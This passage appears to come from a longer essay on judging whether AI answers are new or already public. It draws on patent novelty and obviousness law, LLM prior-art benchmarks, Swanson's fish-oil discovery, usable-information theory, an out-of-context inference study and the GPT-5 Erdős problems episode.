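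Knappich, Hätty and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Is It Novel and Why?* using a larger dataset, FiNE-Patents. It contains 3,658 claims from European patent applications in computing and communications, each paired with the closest earlier patent. Half of the claims are new. European examiners often list which passages disclose which parts of a claim, so the researchers could check the models' reasoning as well as their verdicts. They also balanced the lengths of the new and old claims and removed other obvious clues to which were which.

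BERT, a small model trained on the claims alone, was right 75.2% of the time. It saw no prior art, so it must have been using clues left in the claims' wording. A simpler program relied on expressions such as "wherein" and "characterized", which applicants use to narrow their claims. The best large language model, which did see the earlier patent, scored only 70.7%, but its result is more meaningful. It still scored 67.5% on 278 claims that BERT had got wrong, so it was apparently comparing the documents rather than relying on the same clues.

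The models were worse at showing where an earlier patent disclosed each part of a claim. The best one found 57% of the passages the examiner had cited for a claim, but the examiner had cited only 21% of the passages it returned. The 21% may understate how many of those passages were relevant, because an examiner doesn't cite every relevant passage. Having the model examine each element separately, as an examiner would, made it better at identifying which elements were new but reduced the accuracy of its overall verdicts from 69.1% to 63.3%.

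Knappich and colleagues tested only open-weight models because patent offices need to keep applications confidential. The strongest models of late 2026 might do much better at this comparison, but neither study shows how much.

In both studies, the researchers gave the models the right document, which examiners have to find for themselves. *Novel or Not?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test called PatEx-Gym that includes this search. Wang and colleagues gave AI agents 1,000 US patent applications and a collection of just over a million patents and 52,000 scientific papers. They had checked that the collection contained every document the real examiners cited. The agents could search by keyword or by meaning, open documents that looked relevant, and write a decision.

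The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, had searches that returned 48.7% of the documents the examiners had cited. It opened 35.6% of all the cited documents and used 32.4% in its decisions, so it left out about a third of those its searches had returned.

Its final decisions nevertheless agreed with the examiners' 87.0% of the time. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed 87.6% of the time, although it used only 19.5% of the cited documents. US examiners reject most applications in their first response, so an agent can often agree with them without finding the right evidence, and its decisions alone would make its search look much better than it was.

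The results also depended heavily on whether a search matched words or meanings. BM25, the word-matching formula that OLMoTrace uses to rank documents, found 23.9% of the cited patents in its first 100 results. A specialised program that compares meanings found 46.0%, nearly twice as many but still less than half. The best agent did about as well, with 45.7% in the first 100 patents from its searches.

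These figures probably understate how useful the searches were. The agents got no credit for finding a document other than the one an examiner chose, even if it was just as good. The examiners also cited some documents to show that a claim was obvious, so not every cited document contained a whole invention.

### When a search finds nothing

Finding no match in public text is weak evidence that an answer is new, and even weaker evidence under patent rules, because products and talks can also count as public.

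PatEx-Gym gives a rough idea of how strongly an unsuccessful search suggests that an answer is new. Suppose 100 of 200 chatbot answers have a public source, and a search finds 49% of those sources. The search finds 49 sources and leaves 151 answers that look new, but 51 of those, about a third, do have a source.

The real share could be lower, because each application in PatEx-Gym had about three cited documents and one may be enough to defeat a claim. It could also be much higher, because Wang and colleagues made sure that the documents were there to find. An evaluator searching the web has no such guarantee, and an answer's only source may be in an unscanned thesis or in a language the evaluator didn't try. Searching again with a similar tool may not help much, since it's likely to miss the same documents.

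If a model also compares the answer with the search results, its mistakes may add to the problem. Llama 3 70B was right 81% of the time when it called a claim old, but only 58% of the time when it called one new. An evaluator can check a verdict of "old" by reading the document, but has nothing comparable to read when the verdict is "new".

Patent offices deal with this uncertainty by keeping their decisions open to challenge. In both *Net MoneyIN* and the solar cell case, opponents challenged patents that examiners had already granted. Examiners grant a patent when they don't find a good enough reason to refuse it, and a competitor with more money and a stronger motive may search much longer than they did. When an evaluator reports that a dangerous answer has no public source, the developer has a similar motive to find one.

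When the facts are scattered across pages, however, a better search wouldn't change the result. An examiner who found both page A and page B would still have to call the conservator's method new. Whether it deserved a patent would then depend on how easily a skilled person could have combined the two pages.

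## The patent test of obviousness

A new invention can still fail the second patent test, which European lawyers call inventive step and US lawyers call non-obviousness. Patent offices refuse a claim if a skilled person would have found it obvious from the prior art. Examiners may combine documents for this test, unlike the test for novelty. When the relevant facts are scattered across documents, the examiner has to decide whether putting them together took more than ordinary competence.

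### The problem-solution approach

European examiners usually follow a procedure called the problem-solution approach. The conservator's claim, a method of using solvent S to remove varnish V without harming pigment P, shows how it works.

1. The examiner chooses the closest prior art, a single document that makes the most promising starting point. According to the EPO's *Chapter VII*, part of its guidelines, this is generally a document with a similar purpose that needs few changes to become the invention. Page A ("S dissolves V") would do, since it already covers removing the varnish.
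2. The examiner works out how the claim differs from that document and what the difference achieves. Page A doesn't mention P. The claimed method takes V off a painting that contains P and leaves the pigment intact.
3. The examiner turns that effect into a task, called the objective technical problem. Here it might be to remove V from such a painting without damaging it. Under the EPO's *5. Problem-solution approach*, the wording must not point to the solution, so "check whether S is safe on P" would be unfair to the applicant.
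4. The examiner decides whether the prior art would have prompted the skilled person to make the change, in the expectation of some benefit. It isn't enough that the person could have made it. A conservator could put any liquid in the workshop on a painting, but would need a reason to choose one.

Before using S, a competent conservator would want to know what it does to the pigments. Looking that up would lead them to page B ("S leaves P unharmed"), which gives them a reason to go ahead. The EPO treats a solution reached in several steps as obvious if each step is obvious in light of the ones before, so the claim would probably fail.

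The applicant couldn't avoid a refusal by naming a different starting document from which the method looks harder to reach, because one feasible route is enough to refuse it. Adding a trivial detail wouldn't help either. "Use S to remove V from P on a Tuesday" passes the novelty test, but a feature that contributes nothing technical can't support an inventive step.

### Graham and KSR

The US approach is less structured. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court told judges to establish what the prior art contains, how the claim differs from it, what level of skill is ordinary in the field, and whether there is any objective evidence bearing on obviousness. The USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists examples of such evidence, including commercial success, a long-felt need and other people's failures. If competent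 people had needed an invention for years and failed to produce it, it probably wasn't obvious, however simple it looks now. There is no such record for a chatbot's answer to a question that nobody has asked before.

The Federal Circuit also used to look for a "teaching, suggestion, or motivation" to combine earlier documents. *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) concerned a patent claim that joined an adjustable car pedal to an electronic sensor, both of which already existed. The Federal Circuit faulted the trial judge for not identifying a specific enough reason to join them. The Supreme Court held that this approach was too rigid and that the claim was obvious. It reasoned that a skilled person has ordinary creativity, can see new uses for familiar parts, and can often fit several patents together like pieces of a puzzle. It added that trying something can be obvious when people know of a need and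 have a limited number of predictable options.

On this reasoning, a conservator could see the use of page B even if it came from a guide to mixing paint rather than one about cleaning. The skilled person in European patent law is, formally, less imaginative. Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, call this figure somewhat implausible, since the person has to know all the literature but can't be inventive. But European examiners also accept an implicit prompt to combine documents, so the two offices might well agree about the conservator.

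Patent offices often disagree in practice. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports a 2012 study by Lemley and Sampat, who found that the US office had granted patents on 525 of the 869 applications (60%) that the European Patent Office rejected. Obviousness explains only part of this disagreement, because offices also reject applications for other reasons.

### When combining documents is obvious

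The EPO considers it generally obvious to combine two documents if one clearly refers to the other. If page A ended with "for its effect on pigments, see page B", the applicant would have little basis for arguing that combining the two pages was not obvious.

It is also normally obvious to combine a document with common general knowledge, which is what practitioners in a field already know or can find in its basic textbooks. The EPO doesn't usually treat a single patent or journal article as common general knowledge, but a broad survey might qualify, and so can ordinary articles in a field too new to have textbooks.

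Combining documents is less likely to be obvious if they come from remote fields or contradict each other. The EPO's *D. Inventive step*, a digest of appeal decisions, also covers isolated, very old documents whose advice runs against current practice, including one from 1907. If page B were a 1974 museum bulletin and conservators had since come to avoid S, a skilled person might have had no good reason to rely on the bulletin.

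The number of documents an examiner has to combine is only a rough guide to whether an invention is obvious. Having to add more than one document to the starting point may be a sign of an inventive step, but in case T 278/14 an appeal board rejected the argument that needing three pieces of prior art proved one. Examiners can use a different document for each part of an invention if the parts solve unrelated problems. A chatbot's reply that recommends a solvent for the varnish and a glue for the frame might draw on four papers without containing anything inventive, while a single conclusion drawn from two papers might be much harder to reach.

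### Hindsight

Once someone has explained an invention, it's often easy to describe a series of simple steps that lead to it. The EPO warns examiners about this and points out that the documents in front of them came from a search by someone who already knew what the invention was.

Suppose 40 solvents remove V, each with its own web page, and only S is safe for P. An examiner who has read the claim can search for S and find both pages immediately. A conservator who hasn't read it might go through the solvents one at a time, checking about 20 on average before reaching S, and someone who sees only the two pages side by side would miss that work.

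An evaluator who reads a chatbot's answer and then searches for its parts already knows what to look for, as a patent examiner does after reading an application. Finding the parts on separate public pages proves that the facts were public, but it is much weaker evidence that someone without the answer would have found them.

The rule against hints in the objective technical problem is meant to limit hindsight, as is the requirement that the skilled person *would* have made the change. Neither removes it, because the person applying them has already seen the invention. In the US, that person may also be a judge or juror with no technical training. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* quotes the legal scholar Gregory Mandel, who called the standard "indeterminate", partly because such people can't realistically judge as an expert would.

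### Choosing the skilled person

The conservator's method looked obvious because the skilled person was someone who restores paintings. The EPO presumes that this person has average knowledge and ability, can do routine experiments, and has access to all the prior art. The person may look for ideas in neighbouring fields, and in remote ones if something prompts them to. Examiners can also treat the skilled person as a team.

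Suppose the claim is about painted furniture, and the examiner decides that the skilled person is a furniture restorer who knows wood and varnish but rarely thinks about pigments. This person might have no reason to look for page B, so the method could be inventive. If the examiner pairs the restorer with a paint chemist, the method becomes obvious again, even though pages A and B haven't changed.

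US courts choose the level of skill by considering factors such as the problems that come up in the field, how fast it changes and how much education its workers have. They also have to decide which field is relevant. *Is Patent Law Technology Specific?* gives the example of a patent on DNA, where the field could be biochemistry, molecular biology or biology in general. Narrower specialists usually know more about the details of their subject but less about what lies outside it.

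### Obvious answers that still help

The people evaluators worry about, such as the "novices" in OpenAI's threshold, may know far less than any of these skilled people. In patent law, the skilled person is presumed to know every relevant document, even a thesis that nobody has ever borrowed. *Is Patent Law Technology Specific?* cites a US ruling that real inventors can't be required to have the skilled person's "omniscience".

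A museum volunteer who has never seen page A or page B could learn from a chatbot which solvent to use. The answer would be obvious under patent law, but it might keep the volunteer from ruining the painting. A trial comparing volunteers with and without the chatbot could detect that benefit, which an obviousness test would miss.

Patent law also gives little weight to how long routine work takes. Checking 40 solvents might take a conservator weeks, but the result can still be obvious if every check is routine. A chatbot that named S immediately would save those weeks. Judge Warren worried about this kind of help in the *Progressive* case.

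The test can also overstate an answer's value, because an answer that would surprise every expert may be useless to a beginner who can't apply it. The test suits threats from experts better, such as the teams in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, although real experts haven't read everything either.

Patent law sometimes uses a less well-read person. US law also requires a patent to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. *Is Patent Law Technology Specific?* explains that, for this requirement, courts don't necessarily assume the person knows about hidden documents that would count against the patent in an obviousness test. In 2018, Fischer's *Common General Knowledge in the Age of the Internet* described British decisions that extended common general knowledge to information a skilled person can easily find online. Fischer knew of no similar EPO decisions. A skilled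 person with a search engine is close to the baseline in many uplift studies, but has training that a novice lacks.

### Whether the skilled person uses AI

If most practitioners now use chatbots, patent offices may have to assume that the skilled person does too. This would probably make more inventions obvious, since a more capable person can work out more from the same documents.

In April 2024, the USPTO asked the public how AI affects the test of obviousness. Its earlier consultations had produced conflicting answers. Some people said that AI doesn't change the test because a machine isn't a "person", while others expected widely available AI to raise the ordinary level of skill, as earlier technologies had. Some wanted the office to treat whatever AI contributed to an invention as obvious, while others said that using AI shouldn't make an invention more likely to be obvious.

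Two of the 15 questions in the 2024 consultation are directly relevant to scattered facts. The office asked whether examiners should still have to stay within related fields when AI can search across all of them. If people rarely look in a remote field, combining its literature with that of their own field is unlikely to be obvious, but a chatbot may make the connection for them. The office also asked whether there could be so many AI-generated documents that a diligent person could no longer find the relevant ones. If so, publishing more text would make the facts in it harder to find.

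The USPTO doesn't appear to have settled the matter. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026), a review of the office's AI policies from May, mentions no guidance on the skilled person. The November 2025 guidance it covers, which compares AI to laboratory equipment, is about who counts as the inventor.

In April 2025, a European Patent Office board of appeal held in T 1193/23 that ChatGPT's answers don't represent the skilled person's understanding. According to IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person*, the board reasoned that users don't know what the model learned from and that its answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question. But GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO* reports that a party had cited ChatGPT to show what terms in a patent claim meant, so the board didn't have to decide whether a skilled person would use a chatbot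 to solve a problem.

In February 2026, another board refused to accept an AI system as an inventor. It added, in a passage quoted by Just Patent Law (2026), that inventions developed using AI may involve an inventive step. This statement leaves open what the skilled person would do with the same tools. Clarke-Williams (2026), in *European Patent Office judge says AI could force change in obviousness threshold*, reported a judge's view that the threshold may have to change as AI spreads. *AI and inventive step* (2026), published in August by the law firm Carpmaels, concluded that AI had not fundamentally altered the European test and that it was unclear whether a skilled person in biotechnology or pharmaceuticals would routinely use AI.

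Gierse and colleagues, who are patent attorneys, consider what would happen if examiners assumed the skilled person had a chatbot. An examiner could take an archived model released before the filing date, such as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, give it the objective technical problem and see whether it produced the invention. But the model may answer differently each time, so someone would have to decide how many attempts to allow and how many must succeed. The test also suffers from hindsight, because the examiner writes the question after seeing the invention and might have the model solve a problem that nobody had thought to pose at the time.

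*Evaluating Generative Patent Language Models* (2022) raises the possibility of using a model's probabilities to judge obviousness, with low-probability text counting as non-obvious. This could have the same problem as n-gram novelty, since unusual wording can make text improbable even when the idea is ordinary.

A skilled person with a chatbot would be a worse baseline for measuring uplift than one without. Anything the chatbot readily answered could count as obvious because the imaginary person would have asked it, so the baseline would include the kind of system being evaluated. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by not counting foundation models as public sources.

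## Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome: a finding spread over separate literatures

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. He based this on published articles, not on an experiment of his own. Some articles described what fish oil does to blood, others described the blood of Raynaud's patients, and Swanson was apparently the first to publish the connection between them. This is a real case of scattered facts, unlike the invented example of the conservator's two web pages. Swanson's work also started a field called literature-based discovery, whose researchers use computers to look for similar connections.

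### How Swanson found the connection

Swanson started with articles about Raynaud's. According to *EpiphaNet*, which describes a later search tool, a few of these articles reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and their red blood cells less flexible than normal. He then searched research on blood for titles that didn't mention Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu, 2019) describes a similar link through platelets, the cell fragments that form clots. Platelets tend to clump more in Raynaud's patients, and a fatty acid in fish oil reduces the clumping.

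Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 25 articles on how fish oil changes blood with 34 on how similar changes might relieve Raynaud's. The articles in each group contained almost no references to the other group. He also looked for indirect signs of a connection, such as later papers that cited both groups, earlier papers that both groups cited, or subject terms that tended to occur together, and found none. A specialist who followed up every reference in the Raynaud's articles would therefore probably never have reached the fish-oil research, which Swanson found by trial and error.

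Small and Garfield (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, replied that he had looked only for links of one or two steps. They suggested that a third group of papers, about blood, might connect the other two through a longer chain of citations. They had seen separate groups of papers on AIDS and on a human leukaemia virus merge once researchers discovered a causal connection. But they didn't trace such a chain for fish oil, and they acknowledged that longer chains would produce more possible hypotheses.

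### Undiscovered public knowledge

Swanson later described this reasoning with three letters in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1996), written with the medical researcher Neil Smalheiser. If one literature links A to B and another links B to C, a person who reads both can infer that A might influence C. Here A is fish oil, B is the changes in the blood, and C is Raynaud's.

They look for two literatures that are *complementary*, meaning that combining them reveals something useful that neither reveals alone, and *noninteractive*, meaning that they don't cite each other and other papers don't cite them together. Two such literatures may support a useful conclusion that nobody has noticed, which Swanson called "undiscovered public knowledge".

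"Knowledge" here means what is in the published record, whether or not anyone is aware of it. Swanson and Smalheiser accept that a doctor might have privately thought of treating Raynaud's with fish oil, but they check only whether anyone had published the idea.

The A-B-C scheme doesn't prove that A affects C. If viscous blood were a result of Raynaud's instead of a cause, thinning it might not help patients. The effect of fish oil might also be too small to matter. Swanson and Smalheiser say the aim is to draw attention to a possible connection worth investigating.

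Their computer program, Arrowsmith, takes the titles of articles on A and on C from a user who already suspects a link between them. It lists the words that occur in both sets, leaving out about 5,000 uninformative ones, and the user judges which of the shared words might be a real B. Researchers call this closed discovery. In open discovery the user knows only one end of the chain, as Swanson did when he started from Raynaud's, so there are far more possibilities.

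### What the clinical trials found

The first controlled trial appeared soon afterwards. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah, at Albany Medical College, reported early results in 1988 and the full study in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither the patients nor the researchers knew who had which. They then cooled the patients' hands and timed how long blood took to stop flowing in a finger.

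In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes at the start to 47 minutes after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the form with no known underlying disease, benefited. The researchers could no longer trigger an attack in 5 of 11 such patients on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil.

Swanson (1989) cited the trial as support for his method in a letter also titled *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*. The trial's abstract doesn't mention him and gives a different reason for expecting fish oil to work, so the doctors may have had the idea independently. If they did, the trial would still support the hypothesis, but it would weaken the claim that nobody would have thought of it without his search.

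The medical evidence has not grown much stronger since. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) reviewed 20 randomised trials, three of them on fatty acids like those in fish oil. It found that none of the nutritional supplements had a significant benefit, but also that most of the trials were poor and the literature as a whole was inconclusive. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) searched for papers that mentioned both Raynaud's and fish oil or its main fatty acids, and found only five, three of which were about text mining.

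The 1989 trial, with 32 people, was too small to prove Swanson's hypothesis, although Wren calls the trial a proof and Thilakaratne and colleagues describe Swanson's observations as proven. The hypothesis was new and worth testing, but it is still uncertain whether fish oil works.

### Magnesium and migraine

In 1988 Swanson described eleven indirect connections between migraine and a lack of magnesium. According to Swanson and Smalheiser, more than 12 research groups later found a magnesium deficiency in people with migraine, or an improvement when they took magnesium. But the conclusion was already in print, which weakens what otherwise looks like a better success than fish oil.

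*Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* (Swanson, 2011) describes a 1967 German book on magnesium that included six sentences about stopping migraine attacks with an injection. In 1973, a German doctor named Vosgerau published an article about ten patients whose attacks had stopped after the same treatment. Other researchers cited the article only twice in the next 15 years. As late as 1987, a search of MEDLINE, the main database of medical articles, for titles containing both "migraine" and "magnesium" returned only that article.

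Swanson had discussed these earlier reports in his 1988 paper. Over the next ten years, about 57 articles cited Vosgerau or one of two other neglected papers on the subject, and all but two also cited Swanson. He seems to have revived interest in a result that anyone could have looked up, possibly because his eleven connections offered an explanation for it.

A patent examiner would probably conclude that Vosgerau's article anticipates a claim to treating migraine attacks with magnesium injections. The information would probably also count as public under California's SB 53, since a single article contained it. Yet very few researchers used it until Swanson pointed it out. Similarly, an AI model's solution to an open mathematics problem turned out to be in an old paper.

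### A field that tested itself on a few examples

Researchers in literature-based discovery have mostly tested their programs by trying to repeat Swanson's discoveries. They give a program the literature from before 1986, ask about Raynaud's, and check how high fish oil ranks among its suggestions. Gordon and Lindsay (1996), in *Toward discovery support systems*, replicated the discovery and developed their own search method in the process. In their 2019 review of 176 papers, Thilakaratne and colleagues found that repeating known discoveries was still by far the most common test, and that researchers most often chose Swanson's first two, fish oil and magnesium.

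Developers who know the answer can adjust their program until it finds the fish oil link, but the program may then fail on other questions. Thilakaratne and colleagues give the example of Arrowsmith, which reproduced several known discoveries but missed the links between the amino acid arginine and a growth-related hormone, which Swanson himself had described in 1990.

Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, argues that the field is "built on sand" because it has relied on the same few cases for three decades. He also points out that Swanson had both Raynaud's and migraine. Swanson's choice of subjects was therefore not neutral, and his personal interest may have contributed to discoveries that others credit to the method.

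Wren's results show how hard the original problem is for a computer. He analysed 12.9 million MEDLINE records and ranked the terms connected to Raynaud's by how many intermediate terms they shared with it. Fish oil ranked 1,025th, and it fell to 1,512th with a measure designed to favour more specific connections. Magnesium did better in the list for migraine, at 166th and 458th on the same two measures. Wren explains that some terms, such as "blood", which was in 17.5% of the records, are so common that they connect almost everything.

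Thousands of chains connect Raynaud's to some substance, so finding one is easy. Swanson picked one that was worth a clinical trial, and someone working down Wren's first list would have had to consider 1,024 other candidates before reaching it. An evaluator who checks only whether a chatbot's conclusion follows from public facts gives the chatbot no credit for choosing that conclusion.

A better test uses a cut-off year. The program sees only earlier literature and predicts which pairs of terms will first appear together in later articles. Researchers can repeat this for many terms without knowing the answers in advance. But Moreau objects that most new pairs aren't discoveries. His examples include Ebola virus with professional burnout, and Alzheimer's disease with "elderly". A program can therefore score well by predicting pairs that nobody would find useful. *LION LBD*, which describes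 a tool for cancer research, took a third approach. It searched articles from 2006 to 2016 for actual discoveries with an A-B-C structure, starting with 50 candidates.

Newer AI still faces this difficulty. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that modern systems can search far more literature than any person can read, but that most of the possible paths between concepts are scientifically meaningless. It recommends connecting claims backed by evidence rather than words that happen to occur together, and says that experiments are still needed to establish which connections are correct.

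### The fish-oil hypothesis under the text-based standards

Suppose a chatbot trained only on text from before 1986 had given this answer: "Fish oil makes blood less viscous. Raynaud's patients often have unusually viscous blood. Fish oil may help them."

An exact lookup might match every sentence, so the whole answer could look copied. As with the conservator's answer, n-gram novelty would depend on the phrasing. Neither method would detect the only new part, the connection between the first two sentences.

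A search for documents that mention both fish oil and Raynaud's would do better. It would return little or nothing, which is close to Swanson's own test for literatures that don't interact. But an empty result is normal. For his 2011 article, Swanson paired 18 randomly chosen substances with 47 randomly chosen diseases and searched MEDLINE for each of the 846 pairs. He found no articles for 789 pairs (93%), and few of those are likely to have an undiscovered link.

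The patent test of novelty has the same weakness. It would correctly classify the treatment as new, because no single document disclosed it, but it would also classify almost any untried pairing of a substance and a disease as new.

An examiner applying the obviousness test might decide either way. A skilled person with access to all the literature could have looked for substances that make blood less viscous and found fish oil, which suggests that the treatment was obvious. The applicant could reply that the two fields were remote and point to the lack of citations between them as evidence. If the examiner still found the treatment obvious, the idea would count as having no inventive value, even though real specialists had missed it, as far as the record shows.

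How SB 53 applies again depends on what "form" means. The US compilation rule at least allows for a combination revealing information that its parts don't. None of these standards includes a test of whether the conclusion would help anyone.

The fish-oil case also can't be used to test today's chatbots, because Swanson's paper and hundreds of descriptions of it are now public. A current model that suggests fish oil for Raynaud's may be repeating them. The test would need a model trained only on text from before the paper.

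### Why deriving a conclusion adds no Shannon information

Information theory helps explain why a conclusion drawn entirely from existing text can still be useful. In Claude Shannon's 1948 theory, information is a reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. A yes-or-no question has one bit of uncertainty if both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average amount by which a text X reduces uncertainty about an answer Y.

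The data processing inequality limits what anyone can gain by working on the text. If t(X) is anything computed from X, then:

I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Whatever Swanson derived from the pre-1986 medical literature alone could contain no more information about whether fish oil helps Raynaud's patients than that literature already did. The same limit applies to a language model trained only on that literature, however capable it is. By this measure, any answer a model derives from public text adds zero information, so a brilliant inference scores the same as a copied sentence.

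The clinical trial, by contrast, could add Shannon information about whether fish oil works, because the doctors measured patients instead of computing their results from the literature. Rereading the published articles can't settle a question they leave open.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Shannon's measure treats a text and everything that follows from it as equivalent because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced this reader with one who can use only a certain set of prediction methods, which they call V. Each method assigns probabilities to the possible answers, either with the text or without it. The usable information is:

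I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty the reader can achieve without the text, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with it. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer. With logarithms to base 2, it is zero for a reader who was certain and right, 1 bit for one who gave the true answer a 50% chance, and 2 bits for one who gave it 25%. Xu and colleagues also require that the reader be able to ignore the text, so having it never raises the lowest average penalty. If V contains every possible method, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information.

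The main example is an encrypted message. It has the same Shannon information as the original, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to an ordinary reader until somebody does. Decryption therefore creates usable information, so the data processing inequality doesn't hold for this measure.

The conservator's question works in the same way. Suppose page A is equally likely to state that S dissolves V or that it doesn't, and page B is independently equally likely to state that S is safe for P or that it isn't. The probability that S both dissolves V and is safe for P is then 1/4, so before reading either page the conservator has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether S meets both conditions.

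A conservator who reads both pages learns the answer and gains all 0.81 bits. One who has time only for page A learns the answer if S doesn't dissolve V, but still faces even odds if it does. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.5 bits, so this reader gains 0.31 bits on average. Now suppose a chatbot reads both pages and adds the combined answer to page A.

| Reader | Usable information from the original pages | Usable information after the chatbot's addition |
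|---|---|---|
| Reads both pages | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Reads only page A | 0.31 bits | 0.81 bits |

The chatbot's answer adds no information for the first reader and half a bit for the second, although it uses only what was on the two pages. Similarly, Swanson used only published work, but his conclusion added information for doctors who read about Raynaud's but not about fish oil.

These figures depend on which reader is chosen, just as an obviousness test depends on which skilled person is chosen. They also require a probability for each possible answer. Those probabilities are easy to specify in an invented example, but the chance that fish oil would work was hard to estimate before anyone had tried it. Xu and colleagues tested their measure on problems such as finding which variables in a dataset depend on each other, but didn't use it to compare a chatbot's answers with public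 text.

The measure is also an average over many cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for a single case, which can be negative. If S dissolves V but would damage P, the true answer is "no". A reader who sees only page A, which accurately states that S dissolves V, lowers the probability of "no" from 75% to 50% and so loses 0.58 bits. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes another variant, which measures what a reader can use from one source beyond what another already provides. The paper applies this variant to the internal representations of learning systems.

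Newer work doesn't require choosing a question in advance. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ask how much a learner with limited computing power can learn from data in general. They start with a puzzle about AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Its only inputs were the rules and a training procedure. Because both are short, classical theory implies that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, yet it became better than any human player.

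Finzi and colleagues' measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a limited learner can extract from data, excluding whatever the learner can't predict. A file of random passwords has almost no epiplexity, however long it is, because it has no pattern to learn. Researchers can estimate epiplexity roughly by training a model on the data and adding up how far its error stays above the final level. Finzi and colleagues report that computation can create epiplexity, and that the estimates track how well models perform on later tasks. But epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task, so a high value for the medical literature wouldn't show whether it contained an undiscovered treatment for Raynaud's.

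### Inferring a city from distances

Swanson chose which articles to compare, but a language model may combine facts during training without anyone choosing them. If developers try to keep a dangerous fact out of a model by deleting every document that states it, the remaining documents may still contain enough clues to work it out. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this with harmless facts in *Connecting the Dots*.

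In their main example, they gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on 25,225 short statements about the distances and directions between these hidden cities and known ones. One distance places a city somewhere on a circle around another, and several together locate it. The known city in each statement was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so no training statement mentioned City 50337 and Paris together. They also added small errors to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

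After training, the researchers asked the model what City 50337 was. The prompt included none of the distances, and the model couldn't write out its reasoning. Across ten training runs with different code names, it named the right city 56% of the time on average. When they asked which food people commonly eat there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, the model gave the right answer a 57% probability. That question also required what the model had already learned about food.

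Neither an exact search of these training statements for "City 50337 is Paris" nor a search for documents containing both names would find anything. But the statements contained enough information for anyone with a globe to work out which city it was.

Other tasks gave mixed results. Models trained only on pairs of inputs and outputs could often write down the rule that connected them, such as "add 14", but struggled with more complicated rules. When the pairs came from a mix of two unnamed rules, the models did better than chance but still poorly. Models trained on the results of individual coin flips weren't very accurate at stating how biased the coin was, but those trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time gave that figure a higher probability than those trained on a 70% coin.

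The city task was easier than Swanson's in one respect, because about 5,000 statements all pointed to the same place, whereas Swanson had a few dozen relevant articles among millions. Treutlein and colleagues used data made for the experiment, and they thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make inferences like this in the much more complex situations that matter for safety.

They also found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two. Both models are now several generations old. A current chatbot with a search engine can also put documents side by side and reason about them in writing, which this experiment didn't allow. The results therefore probably understate how well today's systems can connect published facts.

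## Erdős problems: checking whether an AI's answer was already published

Mathematics is a harmless subject for testing how hard it is to tell whether an answer is new. A program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in its language, whereas it is still uncertain whether fish oil helps Raynaud's patients. Once a proof passes, people can concentrate on whether somebody had already published one.

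Many of these arguments concern the thousands of questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed before he died in 1996. He scattered them across papers and letters, so it was hard to find out which ones others had since answered. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, started a website that lists the problems and marks each as open or solved.

### GPT-5 and ten problems listed as open

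The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used to search the web for existing solutions to the listed problems. He told Scientific American (*Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math*) that he would find one "eventually, with enough searching". In autumn 2025 he tried ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from a university to work at OpenAI, then used it to look for more. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), they list ten problems on the site that had published solutions but that nobody had marked as solved, and ten more with published partial progress.

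In October Sellke wrote online that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", which was accurate. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found references to existing solutions. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

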